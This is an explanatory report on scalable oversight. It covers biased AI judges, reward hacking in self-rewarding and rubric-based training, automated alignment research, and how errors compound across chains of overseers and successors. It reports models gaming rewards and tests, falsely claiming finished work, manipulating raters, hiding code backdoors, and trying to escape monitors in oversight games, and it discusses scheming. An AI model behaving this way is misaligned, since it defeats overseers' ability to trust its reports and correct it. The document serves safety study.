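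The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary participants and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Coaching the debaters with a tool based on the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap. The gap closed only when the AI had to write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. In another experiment, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21p out of a £1 bonus, while professional canvassers raised them by 7p.

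The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when restricted. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could hardly tell when claims were false, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

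Unlike overseers, these listeners were giving opinions rather than looking for errors. Nobody argued the other side, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But developers who collect ratings immediately after a conversation would train on opinions when the effect of persuasion is strongest.

### When the judge is another model

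Language models increasingly do the judging. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) summarises earlier findings that these models' verdicts depend on the order, length and emotional tone of the answers, and that the models favour their own outputs.

A model trained on such verdicts can learn the judge's biases. In *RLAR* (2026), models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote answers 30% longer than models whose rewards came partly from fixed rules. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict how a software environment will respond. The model could raise its score by adding praise for itself to its predictions, without making them more accurate. The developers countered this by basing part of the reward on a rule-based check of correctness, which praise couldn't affect.

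A judge's preference for its own answers is harder to measure, because those answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the scores a model gives its own answers with reference judgements of their quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds a comparison with a different model of similar ability. Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a better one 40% of the time, and prefers the other model's wrong answer 34% of the time. Only the 6-point difference is evidence of self-preference, because the other 34 points may be due to hard questions.

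Using a different judge may not remove the problem of self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that judges also favour models from their own family and models that behave like them. An amplified overseer made from copies of one model might therefore favour a successor that shares its habits, including its bad ones. Both ways of measuring self-preference require already knowing which answers are good.

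### Models that train on their own verdicts

The simplest substitute for an objective is to let a model reward itself. For example, a model can answer a question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward drives the model towards the answer it was already most likely to give. If it starts by giving the right answer 35% of the time and a particular wrong answer 45% of the time, it will end up always giving that wrong answer and receiving the maximum reward for it.

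Self-judgement can still help for a while. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was rewarded according to its own evaluations of its answers. Its reasoning became much more accurate at first, but then accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward without improving what the reward is supposed to measure. Including correct answers for 1% of the training prompts prevented the fall in accuracy.

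This result is encouraging for tasks where developers can obtain a few reliable answers. But the researchers could see the collapse only because they had an answer key, since the reward didn't show it. They could also have used the key to stop training in time, though they point out that stopping early doesn't fix the underlying weakness. When a model judges itself, every update also changes the judge, so any claim that the judge has improved depends on the answers the researchers held back.

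Stories have no such answers. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that models trained directly on their own verification inserted strings of stray symbols into their fiction. Their score for repeated phrases, where lower is better, also rose from 11.51 to 13.58. Another method, which compares stories in pairs and gradually changes the criteria, lowered it to 7.52. Any reader would notice stray symbols in the middle of a sentence, so people can easily spot some faults that are hard for an AI judge to detect. A quick look at samples would catch this kind of hacking, but not hacking that also fools people.

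### Written principles

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write general principles about what is good, and a model uses them to guide its own improvement. The principles are the same for every task, so the model decides what they mean in each case.

Suppose one of the principles is to treat all districts fairly. One AI judge might approve a transit plan that gives every district the same number of buses, while another might approve a plan that gives more to districts where few people own cars. Both can cite the principle, so the principle doesn't show which judge is better. Developers who replace one judge with the other have to read the verdicts and decide for themselves, or use a separate test.

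The separate tests can be weak too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) includes Constitutional AI among methods that assume human judgements, when suitably combined, are a sound basis for training. It cites a review that found most major papers on human feedback don't report how often the raters agreed. Writing the judgements down as principles makes them easier to inspect and dispute, but doesn't show that a model applies them as the people who wrote them would.

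### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular question, so researchers can see exactly where a judge goes wrong. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

reward = (weight of wanted features present + weight of unwanted features absent) / total weight.

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for mentioning a heart attack, 4 for advising an emergency call and 1 for not inventing a drug dose. An answer that does the first two but invents a dose scores 9 out of 10.

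In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong AI judge to score its answers against rubrics. They checked the results with a panel of three leading models from different companies. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones, and the strong judge agreed on about 92% of both.

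As training went on, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit. They counted how much of this new credit all three panel members rejected:

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Despite the 82.9% agreement rate, by the end of training nearly two thirds of the model's new credit in medicine was for criteria the panel unanimously said it hadn't met. As in the memo example, the judge's initial accuracy didn't predict how accurately it would judge outputs shaped by its own approval. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge improved and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving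 when training ended.

Even a judge that applies a rubric well can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important. When the panel could see the rubrics, it preferred the model trained with the strong medical judge to the original model on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubrics it preferred the original on 78.4%. It rated the trained model's answers about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but nearly three points lower for conciseness, about one point lower for both relevance and overall quality, and 0.85 points lower for factual correctness.

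The likely reason is that a rubric's author can much more easily list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the weight. Training raised the share of these criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of the criteria for avoiding faults fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also became longer and contained more false claims. The researchers say that these patterns don't prove the cause.

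In this experiment, one model judged improvement during training and a panel of three others judged it afterwards. The only human judgments came from physicians and scientists, whose grading Mahmoud and colleagues used to check the panel. The panel agreed with them about as well as such experts agree with one another, but that check covered individual criteria, not overall preferences. The claim that the answers got worse overall therefore rests largely on the unaided impressions of three models, which could share a bias.

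The researchers also propose a warning sign that needs no panel. They have the model write answers while it can see the rubric, then compare how likely it was to write them with the rubric and without it. The two likelihoods get closer as the model learns the rubric. In all four main training runs, this closeness correlated at 0.91 or higher with the panel's rubric scores and peaked within 100 training steps of them. Developers could therefore use it to decide when to stop training. But it measures only how well the model has learned the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

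Other researchers try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step so that a model can't rely on a fixed template. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge known biases so that they can identify when a model starts to exploit one. Developers who don't know their judge's biases would still need an independent measure of quality to tell whether any of these methods had worked.

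### AI researchers with measures chosen by people

In an experiment published in April 2026, Anthropic tested whether AI agents can do alignment research when people choose the measure of success. The agents looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weak supervisor. They recovered 97% of the performance gap between the two, whereas two human researchers had recovered 23% in seven days. The Decoder reported in its headline that the results then "vanished in production".

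A later study included more checks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, such as deception and flattery. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, ran it and received a score on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

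(trained model − original model) / (1 − original model).

The agents then tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method achieves 0.4 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third, its geometric mean is 0, so an agent can't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing well on the others.

For each failure, the researchers hid one benchmark from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the original model on this hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They reduced almost every kind of bad behaviour in conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool that nobody had used to choose them. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, which supports the decision to use several.

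A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents rerunning an unchanged method and hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result. The researchers warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

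In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and achieved a Petri score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was optimising its Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

The agents had an explicit objective throughout, because people had chosen the failures, the benchmarks and the hidden tests. The hidden tests are good evidence that the methods did more than exploit the visible scores, but they aren't evidence that the agents could judge research that has no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that convincing results in such research may contain errors nobody detects.

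### Where approval does track quality

A good argument for training on approval is that people can often recognise good work they couldn't have produced. For example, a passenger who could never design a timetable can see that the last bus leaves before the last train arrives. Human feedback has also made models much better at following instructions, without anyone having written a formula for it.

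The experiments suggest when to trust approval. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment, the reward model was given the story, and training for approval raised accuracy by 23 points. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, a more accurate judge kept the share of unearned credit low and roughly halved the decline in overall quality. Approval also tends to be most useful early on, while a model still makes many mistakes its judge can detect.

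Developers can sometimes catch the remaining problems by reading a few samples. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this usually works, but point out that developers are also human, so an output that misleads the judges may mislead the developers as well.

Supporters of amplification can reply that help will make subtle faults obvious. In the memo example, an assistant that lowered the official's approval of subtly bad memos from 90% to 70% would reverse the trend, but the help has to work on exactly those memos. In Shi and colleagues' study, people were more accurate overall with help but caught fewer of the helper's own mistakes.

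Officials reviewing a transit plan can check whether its buses meet the trains, but they can't tell from the plan whether its passenger forecast is right. The city could train its assistants on officials' approval of the timetable now, and wait for passenger counts before rewarding the forecast.

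## How do errors of judgement affect reliability over repeated rounds?

Suppose the city replaces its overseer from time to time, and the current overseer decides whether to accept each proposed successor. Out of 100 proposed successors, 80 are better than the current overseer and 20 are worse. The overseer accepts 90% of the better ones and 30% of the worse ones, which is 72 better successors and 6 worse ones. So 6 of the 78 accepted successors, or 7.7%, are worse.

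That may be tolerable for a single decision. But if errors are independent, the chance of accepting at least one worse successor in ten rounds is

1 − (1 − 0.077)¹⁰ ≈ 0.55.

To bring this down to 5%, the overseer would have to accept fewer than 2% of the worse proposals instead of 30%.

The harm from one bad choice depends on how it affects later choices. If every better successor adds a point of quality and every worse one subtracts a point, quality still rises by about 8.5 points on average over ten rounds. But a worse overseer may also be worse at choosing successors. If it accepts 60% of the worse proposals, 14% of the successors it accepts will be worse, so one mistake makes the next more likely.

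The 55% figure also holds only if errors in different rounds are independent. If every round relies on the same mistaken assumption, errors happen together. In the extreme case, the chance of any error in ten rounds is only 7.7%, but when there is one, all ten choices are wrong and no later overseer notices.

### Failures within a single round

Errors can also multiply within a round, because an amplified overseer makes many calls to a weaker one. Suppose each copy of an agent has a 1% chance of failing badly, and one failed copy ruins the group's answer. A group of ten copies then fails 9.6% of the time. If developers distil that group into a new agent and combine ten copies of it, the new group fails 63% of the time. After one more round, the failure rate is above 99.9%.

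Christiano recognised this problem in 2016 and proposed to alternate capability amplification with what he called reliability amplification, which turns a policy that usually works into one that fails much less often. His method is a vote:

1. Pick three agents at random and let them talk for a while.
2. Each agent proposes an action.
3. Each agent votes for all the proposals it approves of.
4. The group chooses at random among the proposals with the most votes.

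Suppose three agents each make a proposal and then vote, and each agent has a small chance ε of being bad. Two bad agents could control the vote, but the chance of drawing two is only about 3ε². The chance of drawing exactly one is about 3ε, so picking one of the three proposals at random would still fail with probability of about ε. Voting therefore helps only if good agents can recognise good proposals, or each other, better than chance.

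In the ideal case, good agents always agree on the right answer, and the method becomes an ordinary majority vote. If three independent judges are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

Christiano explained why real overseers would find this harder than computers that repeat a calculation. There may be 99 good answers and one bad one. If good agents choose different answers and can't recognise one another's as good, voting can't reduce a 1% error rate. A bad agent may also be much cleverer than the others, and could steer the others towards whichever of two good-looking proposals has a flaw they can't foresee. Agents that spend time criticising others' proposals also have less time to think about their own.

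A series of decisions is harder still. Three agents might each have a different plan for a bus network. If the group votes for one agent's first step, it commits to that agent's plan. If that agent later fails, the others may not know how to continue. Christiano's solution requires the agents to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue.

Since voting costs some capability, he also had to show that the two kinds of amplification could produce a net gain. Suppose capability amplification adds Δ′ units of capability and multiplies the failure rate by R′, while voting costs Δ units and divides the failure rate by R. Developers can improve both capability and reliability if

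Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

For example, suppose amplification improves the overseer by 5 units and makes failures ten times as common, while voting worsens it by 4 units and makes failures a hundred times rarer. Two amplifications and one vote then add 6 units without changing the failure rate. If voting only halves the failure rate, offsetting the extra failures from one amplification takes more than three votes and loses about 13 units, so the overseer gets worse. Christiano thought a favourable balance was quite plausible but "definitely not a sure thing".

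One commenter pointed out that voting lowers accuracy on questions where agents usually fail. If each of three independent judges is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. The commenter inferred that Christiano was mainly concerned with failures of motivation that don't depend on the question, and asked where such failures would come from.

Some training methods average out random errors without a vote. If an overseer's ratings are randomly wrong 1% of the time, the expected reward for an action changes by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an agent trained on those ratings should still avoid terrible actions. An overseer that is always wrong about the same 1% of actions does not give this protection.

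### Mistakes that judges share

Now suppose the three judges are all wrong on the same 5% of questions and make independent errors on the other 95%. If each judge is still right 90% of the time overall, each is right 94.7% of the time on that other 95%.

| Number of judges | Majority right if all errors are independent | Majority right with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
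| 3 | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 95% |

Adding more judges can't raise their combined accuracy above 95%. One can't detect this limit from a single judge's accuracy, which is the same in both columns, or from how often the judges agree, since they always agree on questions in the blind spot.

The same problem affects developers who combine safety techniques in the hope that one will catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether influential techniques fail independently or in the same circumstances. Training on human feedback, for example, depends on raters consistently rewarding harmless behaviour. If similar raters then check the trained model, their check is likely to fail where the training did.

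Using different models could reduce shared errors, but developers would need some that are already good. In the talk *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Adam Kalai describes a way to combine models that has safety guarantees even if an adversary controls fewer than half of them. The guarantees depend on how much the good models' outputs overlap. Kalai says he doesn't know how developers would get the good models.

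Language models built by different companies may still learn from much of the same text and from raters with similar habits. Feng and colleagues found that combining three strong models barely made their verdicts more consistent. Assuming independent errors is even less realistic for amplification, which typically uses many copies of one model or person.

### Can imperfect copies make an aligned whole?

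Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote the critique in which subagents carry out an optimisation technique that none of them understands. He also doubted that developers could repeatedly copy an aligned overseer without losing its alignment. Christiano answered him point by point.

Yudkowsky imagined a network that plays Go somewhat better the longer it runs. Developers train a second network to start from the state the first reached after 100 steps, let it run for longer, and repeat. If the original network can't keep improving with more time, neither can the chain, because the training uses only the judgements the networks settle on, not the results of games. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to eventually reach good enough answers, even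 if each person had only a short time.

Imperfect copying is another source of error. Yudkowsky accepted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, but asked how quickly this stops being true as the imitation gets worse. An imitation of Christiano whose only difference was a five-point lower IQ would probably be safe, but one that people merely couldn't distinguish from him might have any fault that people can't detect. Each later round adds another layer of imitation, because the new model copies a group whose members are already imperfect copies.

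Christiano also expected imitation to be imperfect. In his view, misalignment results from specific pressures, such as training a system hard towards a goal that differs from what people want, rather than appearing by itself. He proposed starting with weak agents that aren't under such pressures, combining them without introducing any, and repeating the process. He expected the copies to "mess up all over the place", but thought that being less competent wouldn't give them different aims.

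Christiano relied on a smarter overseer to catch any faults that arose. In each round, the overseer would use its insight into the weaker agent's reasoning to detect harmful side effects, and would search for situations where the agent was likely to misbehave, so a small fault in one generation need not pass to the next. He thought both tasks were hard, and wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

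Yudkowsky replied that a smarter overseer might be smarter than its members in a way they can't follow. If developers trained a clever system to win the approval of many people who each work for a day, he would expect it to manipulate them. Christiano agreed that aligned members can carry out misaligned optimisation, and that amplification works only if it improves capability without causing such optimisation. He thought their real disagreement was about whether people can divide difficult thinking into parts they understand, and he hoped to find simple tasks on which they would predict different results.

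If Christiano is right, most of the worse successors in the opening example would be worse because they are less competent, and their mistakes would be relatively harmless. The few with different aims would matter much more, but his argument doesn't include an estimate of how often an overseer would accept one.

### Drift or self-correction

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* argues that "preserving alignment" isn't a well-defined requirement, because an agent can be aligned for one set of tasks and powers but not for another. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends messages. A new overseer that is shown to be safe on its predecessor's tasks may still be unsafe on the harder tasks it is meant to take on, where it will have more options.

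The post also describes how the effects of a harmless habit could build up over several rounds. A person asks several assistants for a plan and stops them all as soon as one produces a plan they like. Distillation then favours assistants that quickly produce acceptable plans. After a few more rounds, the assistants could be very good at manipulating the person, who relies on the same assistants for the tools to notice this. The post compares amplification to a random walk because nobody has defined the end goal and imperfect local criteria determine each step.

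A commenter on the post objected that corrigibility should keep the process on course, because an agent that had learned it slightly wrong would still welcome correction. The commenter conceded that this advantage might be an illusion and that corrigibility could be as hard to learn as values.

The disagreement can be put as a disagreement about a number that the opening example leaves out. Suppose a sound overseer accepts a faulty successor 7.7% of the time, while a faulty overseer has some chance of being replaced by a sound one. The share of overseers with a fault then depends heavily on that chance of repair:

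| Chance of repair per round | Faulty after 10 rounds | Faulty after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | More than 99.9% |
| 5% | 45% | 61% |
| 50% | 13% | 13% |

Without repair, failure becomes almost certain over many rounds. With a constant chance of repair, *r*, the share of faulty overseers instead levels off at 0.077/(0.077 + *r*). But a fault that also keeps people from finding it would bring the chance of repair close to zero.

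Errors of judgement might also become rarer over the rounds. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers handing almost all safety research and strategic decisions to AI systems. It describes a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AI systems are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. The first generation wouldn't have to be perfect, because each generation would improve on the last. If the error rate started at 7.7% and halved with each generation, the chance of ever accepting a worse successor would be at most about 15%, however many rounds there were.

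The post's author is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but unsure how it works or how hard it would be to reach. Besides having good intentions, the systems would have to avoid catastrophic decisions in areas with little feedback. They would also have to spend effort on staying in the basin, which the author thinks could range from a negligible amount to ten times the effort spent on capabilities. If rival developers were close behind, there might not be time for that work.

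The author guesses, with a question mark in the original, that AI systems given a good start and about a month's lead over outside dangers would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. This estimate assumes that developers have already avoided AI systems that secretly work against them. It also assumes that the starting systems are good enough, even though people can't effectively check the results of their work on improving their successors. The guess therefore supports the idea of self-correction only for someone who already believes developers can get a good start.

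Google DeepMind's safety researchers have suggested using each generation of aligned AI to judge the next. In an online discussion of the idea, a critic expected a new model to be at most as well aligned as its predecessor, and probably less. One of the researchers replied that alignment could improve or decline. It could improve because a more powerful model might be better at finding inputs on which it would misbehave, which would let developers train its successor on a wider range of situations. This method works only for misbehaviour that someone can recognise once the model has found it.

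*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects to relying on this at all. It argues that companies planning to have slightly superhuman AI align its successors don't expect to solve the problem themselves, and would be using a method nobody has used before on a problem of unknown difficulty. That is a good reason to doubt confident estimates of the chance of repair, though it doesn't show that the chance is low.

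### Measuring chains of overseers

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that tries to escape oversight. They gave each model one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, then compared both with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

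The four games were:

- **Mafia.** Five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them. Both sides improved with general ability, but the villagers improved faster.
- **Debate.** The judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. On the main dataset, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning.
- **Backdoor Code.** One model hides a malicious function in a program, and another inspects the program. The attackers improved faster, mainly because more capable models produced more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors weren't harder to spot.
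- **Wargames.** An AI tries to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months while a monitor tries to prevent it. Monitors improved with general ability, and the AI trying to escape didn't.

The researchers then calculated how likely oversight was to succeed if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which oversaw the next, up to a target 400 Elo points above the first overseer. A 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time. Even with the best number of steps, the whole chain had an estimated 13.5% chance of success in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by picking a side at random.

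The estimates come from multiplying the probabilities of success at each step. If H is the Houdini's rating in the game and G is the Guard's, the Guard wins a step with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

More steps make each contest easier, because the two models are closer in ability, but also add another chance to fail. Consider the simplest version, in which both sides' game ratings rise point for point with general ability and the target is 800 points above the first overseer. In one game, the overseer has an 800-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. In the other, equally able players are evenly matched. The formula gives these probabilities that the whole chain succeeds:

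| Number of steps | Game that favours the overseer | Evenly matched game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 83% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 88% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 85% | Less than 0.01% |
| 20 | 78% | Less than 0.001% |

Christiano's preference for small changes therefore makes sense if overseeing is easier than escaping oversight, though even then too many steps can reduce reliability. If the two are equally hard, adding steps only reduces reliability. Whether small steps are safer depends on the task, and the four games had quite different patterns.

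The calculation assumes that a single failure makes the whole chain fail, as in the first row of the repair table. Engels and colleagues note that real steps may depend on one another, which could make errors compound or weaken. They played only single steps and calculated the success rates for chains from the results. They also told the models to be deceptive rather than training them to be, and the backdoors were often obvious to people. The success rates therefore predict poorly how current systems would perform, but the formula shows which quantities developers would have to measure.

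The researchers also suggest describing a repeated process by its half-life, the time after which the chance of still being in control is 50%. If every worse successor in the opening example caused a permanent loss of control, the half-life would be between eight and nine rounds. With a 1% chance of loss per round, it would be about 69 rounds.

### AI systems that assess their successors

Developers already use AI systems for some alignment research, and could eventually rely on them to judge whether the next generation is safe. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, consider such a plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Several copies of one generation work with human researchers to align the next, then estimate the probability that it isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, developers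 deploy the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor.

At first, agents run experiments while people choose the measures and decide what the results mean. Later, agents invent the measures and write most of the safety assessment, and people act more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. A flaw in an agent's measure can then affect all the research that uses it.

Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agent isn't scheming, and so isn't sabotaging the research, but argue that the plan can still fail because alignment research contains many hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. These tasks have no clear criteria, and human judgement of them is systematically flawed. People are good at some fuzzy tasks, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, but may be confidently wrong about others, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model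 reveals about a much larger one.

Human researchers make such mistakes too, but the paper predicts that they will be harder to find in research done by AI agents. Training for approval favours errors that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the experiment's purpose to the model under test. A person can easily correct that once they see it, but models can pick up on much subtler clues. Agents can also produce far more research than people have time to review, and some of it may eventually depend on arguments that nobody can follow.

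The paper cites developers' own tests with impossible coding problems as evidence that training doesn't reliably prevent bad work on hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Those failures are fairly easy to catch, since everyone involved knows the task is impossible. They are weaker evidence about subtle errors in research, which such counts would miss.

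### Ten papers with one assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all indicate the next agent isn't scheming but share an assumption about how AI systems form their behaviour. If that assumption is wrong, all ten may be worthless.

To see how much this could matter, suppose someone initially considers scheming and not scheming equally likely. Each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming as if it is. Treated as independent, the ten papers change the odds by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and leave a probability of scheming of about 0.1%. Now suppose that there remains a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the papers reveal nothing and the probability is still 50%. The overall probability of scheming is then

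0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.051,

or about fifty times higher. A thousand more papers with the same assumption couldn't bring it below 5%.

Some shared assumptions are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same technique to inspect a model. Others are harder to find, such as those that come from the agents' common training or from biases that all the reviewers have. The connections between papers can also change. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that ruled this out becomes unreliable at once.

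The difficulty remains even if developers split the assessment into smaller questions. Debate traces a conclusion to one disputed step, but a safety assessment has to combine many probabilities that may all be wrong for the same reason. Someone must still judge how closely those probabilities are connected. Developers could ask an agent to pick a few decisive papers, but they would then have to trust the agent's choice.

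In many sciences, later work corrects such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Being wrong for decades did little harm. But if a safety assessment is too optimistic, developers may deploy a misaligned agent before anyone finds the mistake, and they could discover it through the agent's behaviour.

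### Fallible checks and possible tests

One reply is that developers can change the training and try again if tests catch a problem. Anthropic has described a trial-and-error approach of this kind, called Bumpers, that could adequately align early highly capable systems without a theoretical breakthrough. Anthropic acknowledges that this largely gives up on principled, highly confident arguments for safety, and that reusing the same tests many times creates pressure that undermines the tests. For example, if a faulty model has a 30% chance of passing on each attempt and retraining never removes the fault, it has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

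Redwood Research proposes handing over work gradually. If AI systems are reliable at everything except strategic decisions, people can keep making those decisions until a later generation of AI is good enough. Redwood Research also proposes deferring to AI systems that are only slightly more capable than necessary, because people can check their work more easily. Both measures give developers more time to find mistakes while they can still correct them, but they don't help much with mistakes that people and AI systems share.

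Bowkis and colleagues don't claim that automated alignment research is bound to fail, and they propose ways to find out how well it works. Researchers could use problems that are hard for non-experts but easy for experts, as in sandwiching. They could also use research projects that finished after an agent's training data ended. With such problems, researchers could:

- give agents the notes and code from a half-finished project and compare their progress with that of the original team;
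- ask agents to predict sets of related events, to test whether they allow for shared causes;
- have non-experts and agents work in differently organised teams, and see which teams reach the correct result;
- have one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with help from agents, tries to find them.

The paper also suggests asking an agent to replace a large body of research with a few new studies that contain as much of its information as possible. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. Reviewers would have less to read and fewer connections to consider. However, an error in the original research could survive in the shorter version, because the score rewards reproducing the original conclusions whether or not they are true.

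Predicting related events is closest to the problem of the ten papers, because an agent that treats connected evidence as independent will be overconfident in a way researchers can measure. But most of the proposed tests cover only one generation. To estimate how errors build up, researchers could give agents problems with known answers, have them choose their successors for several rounds, and count how many faults later generations repair.
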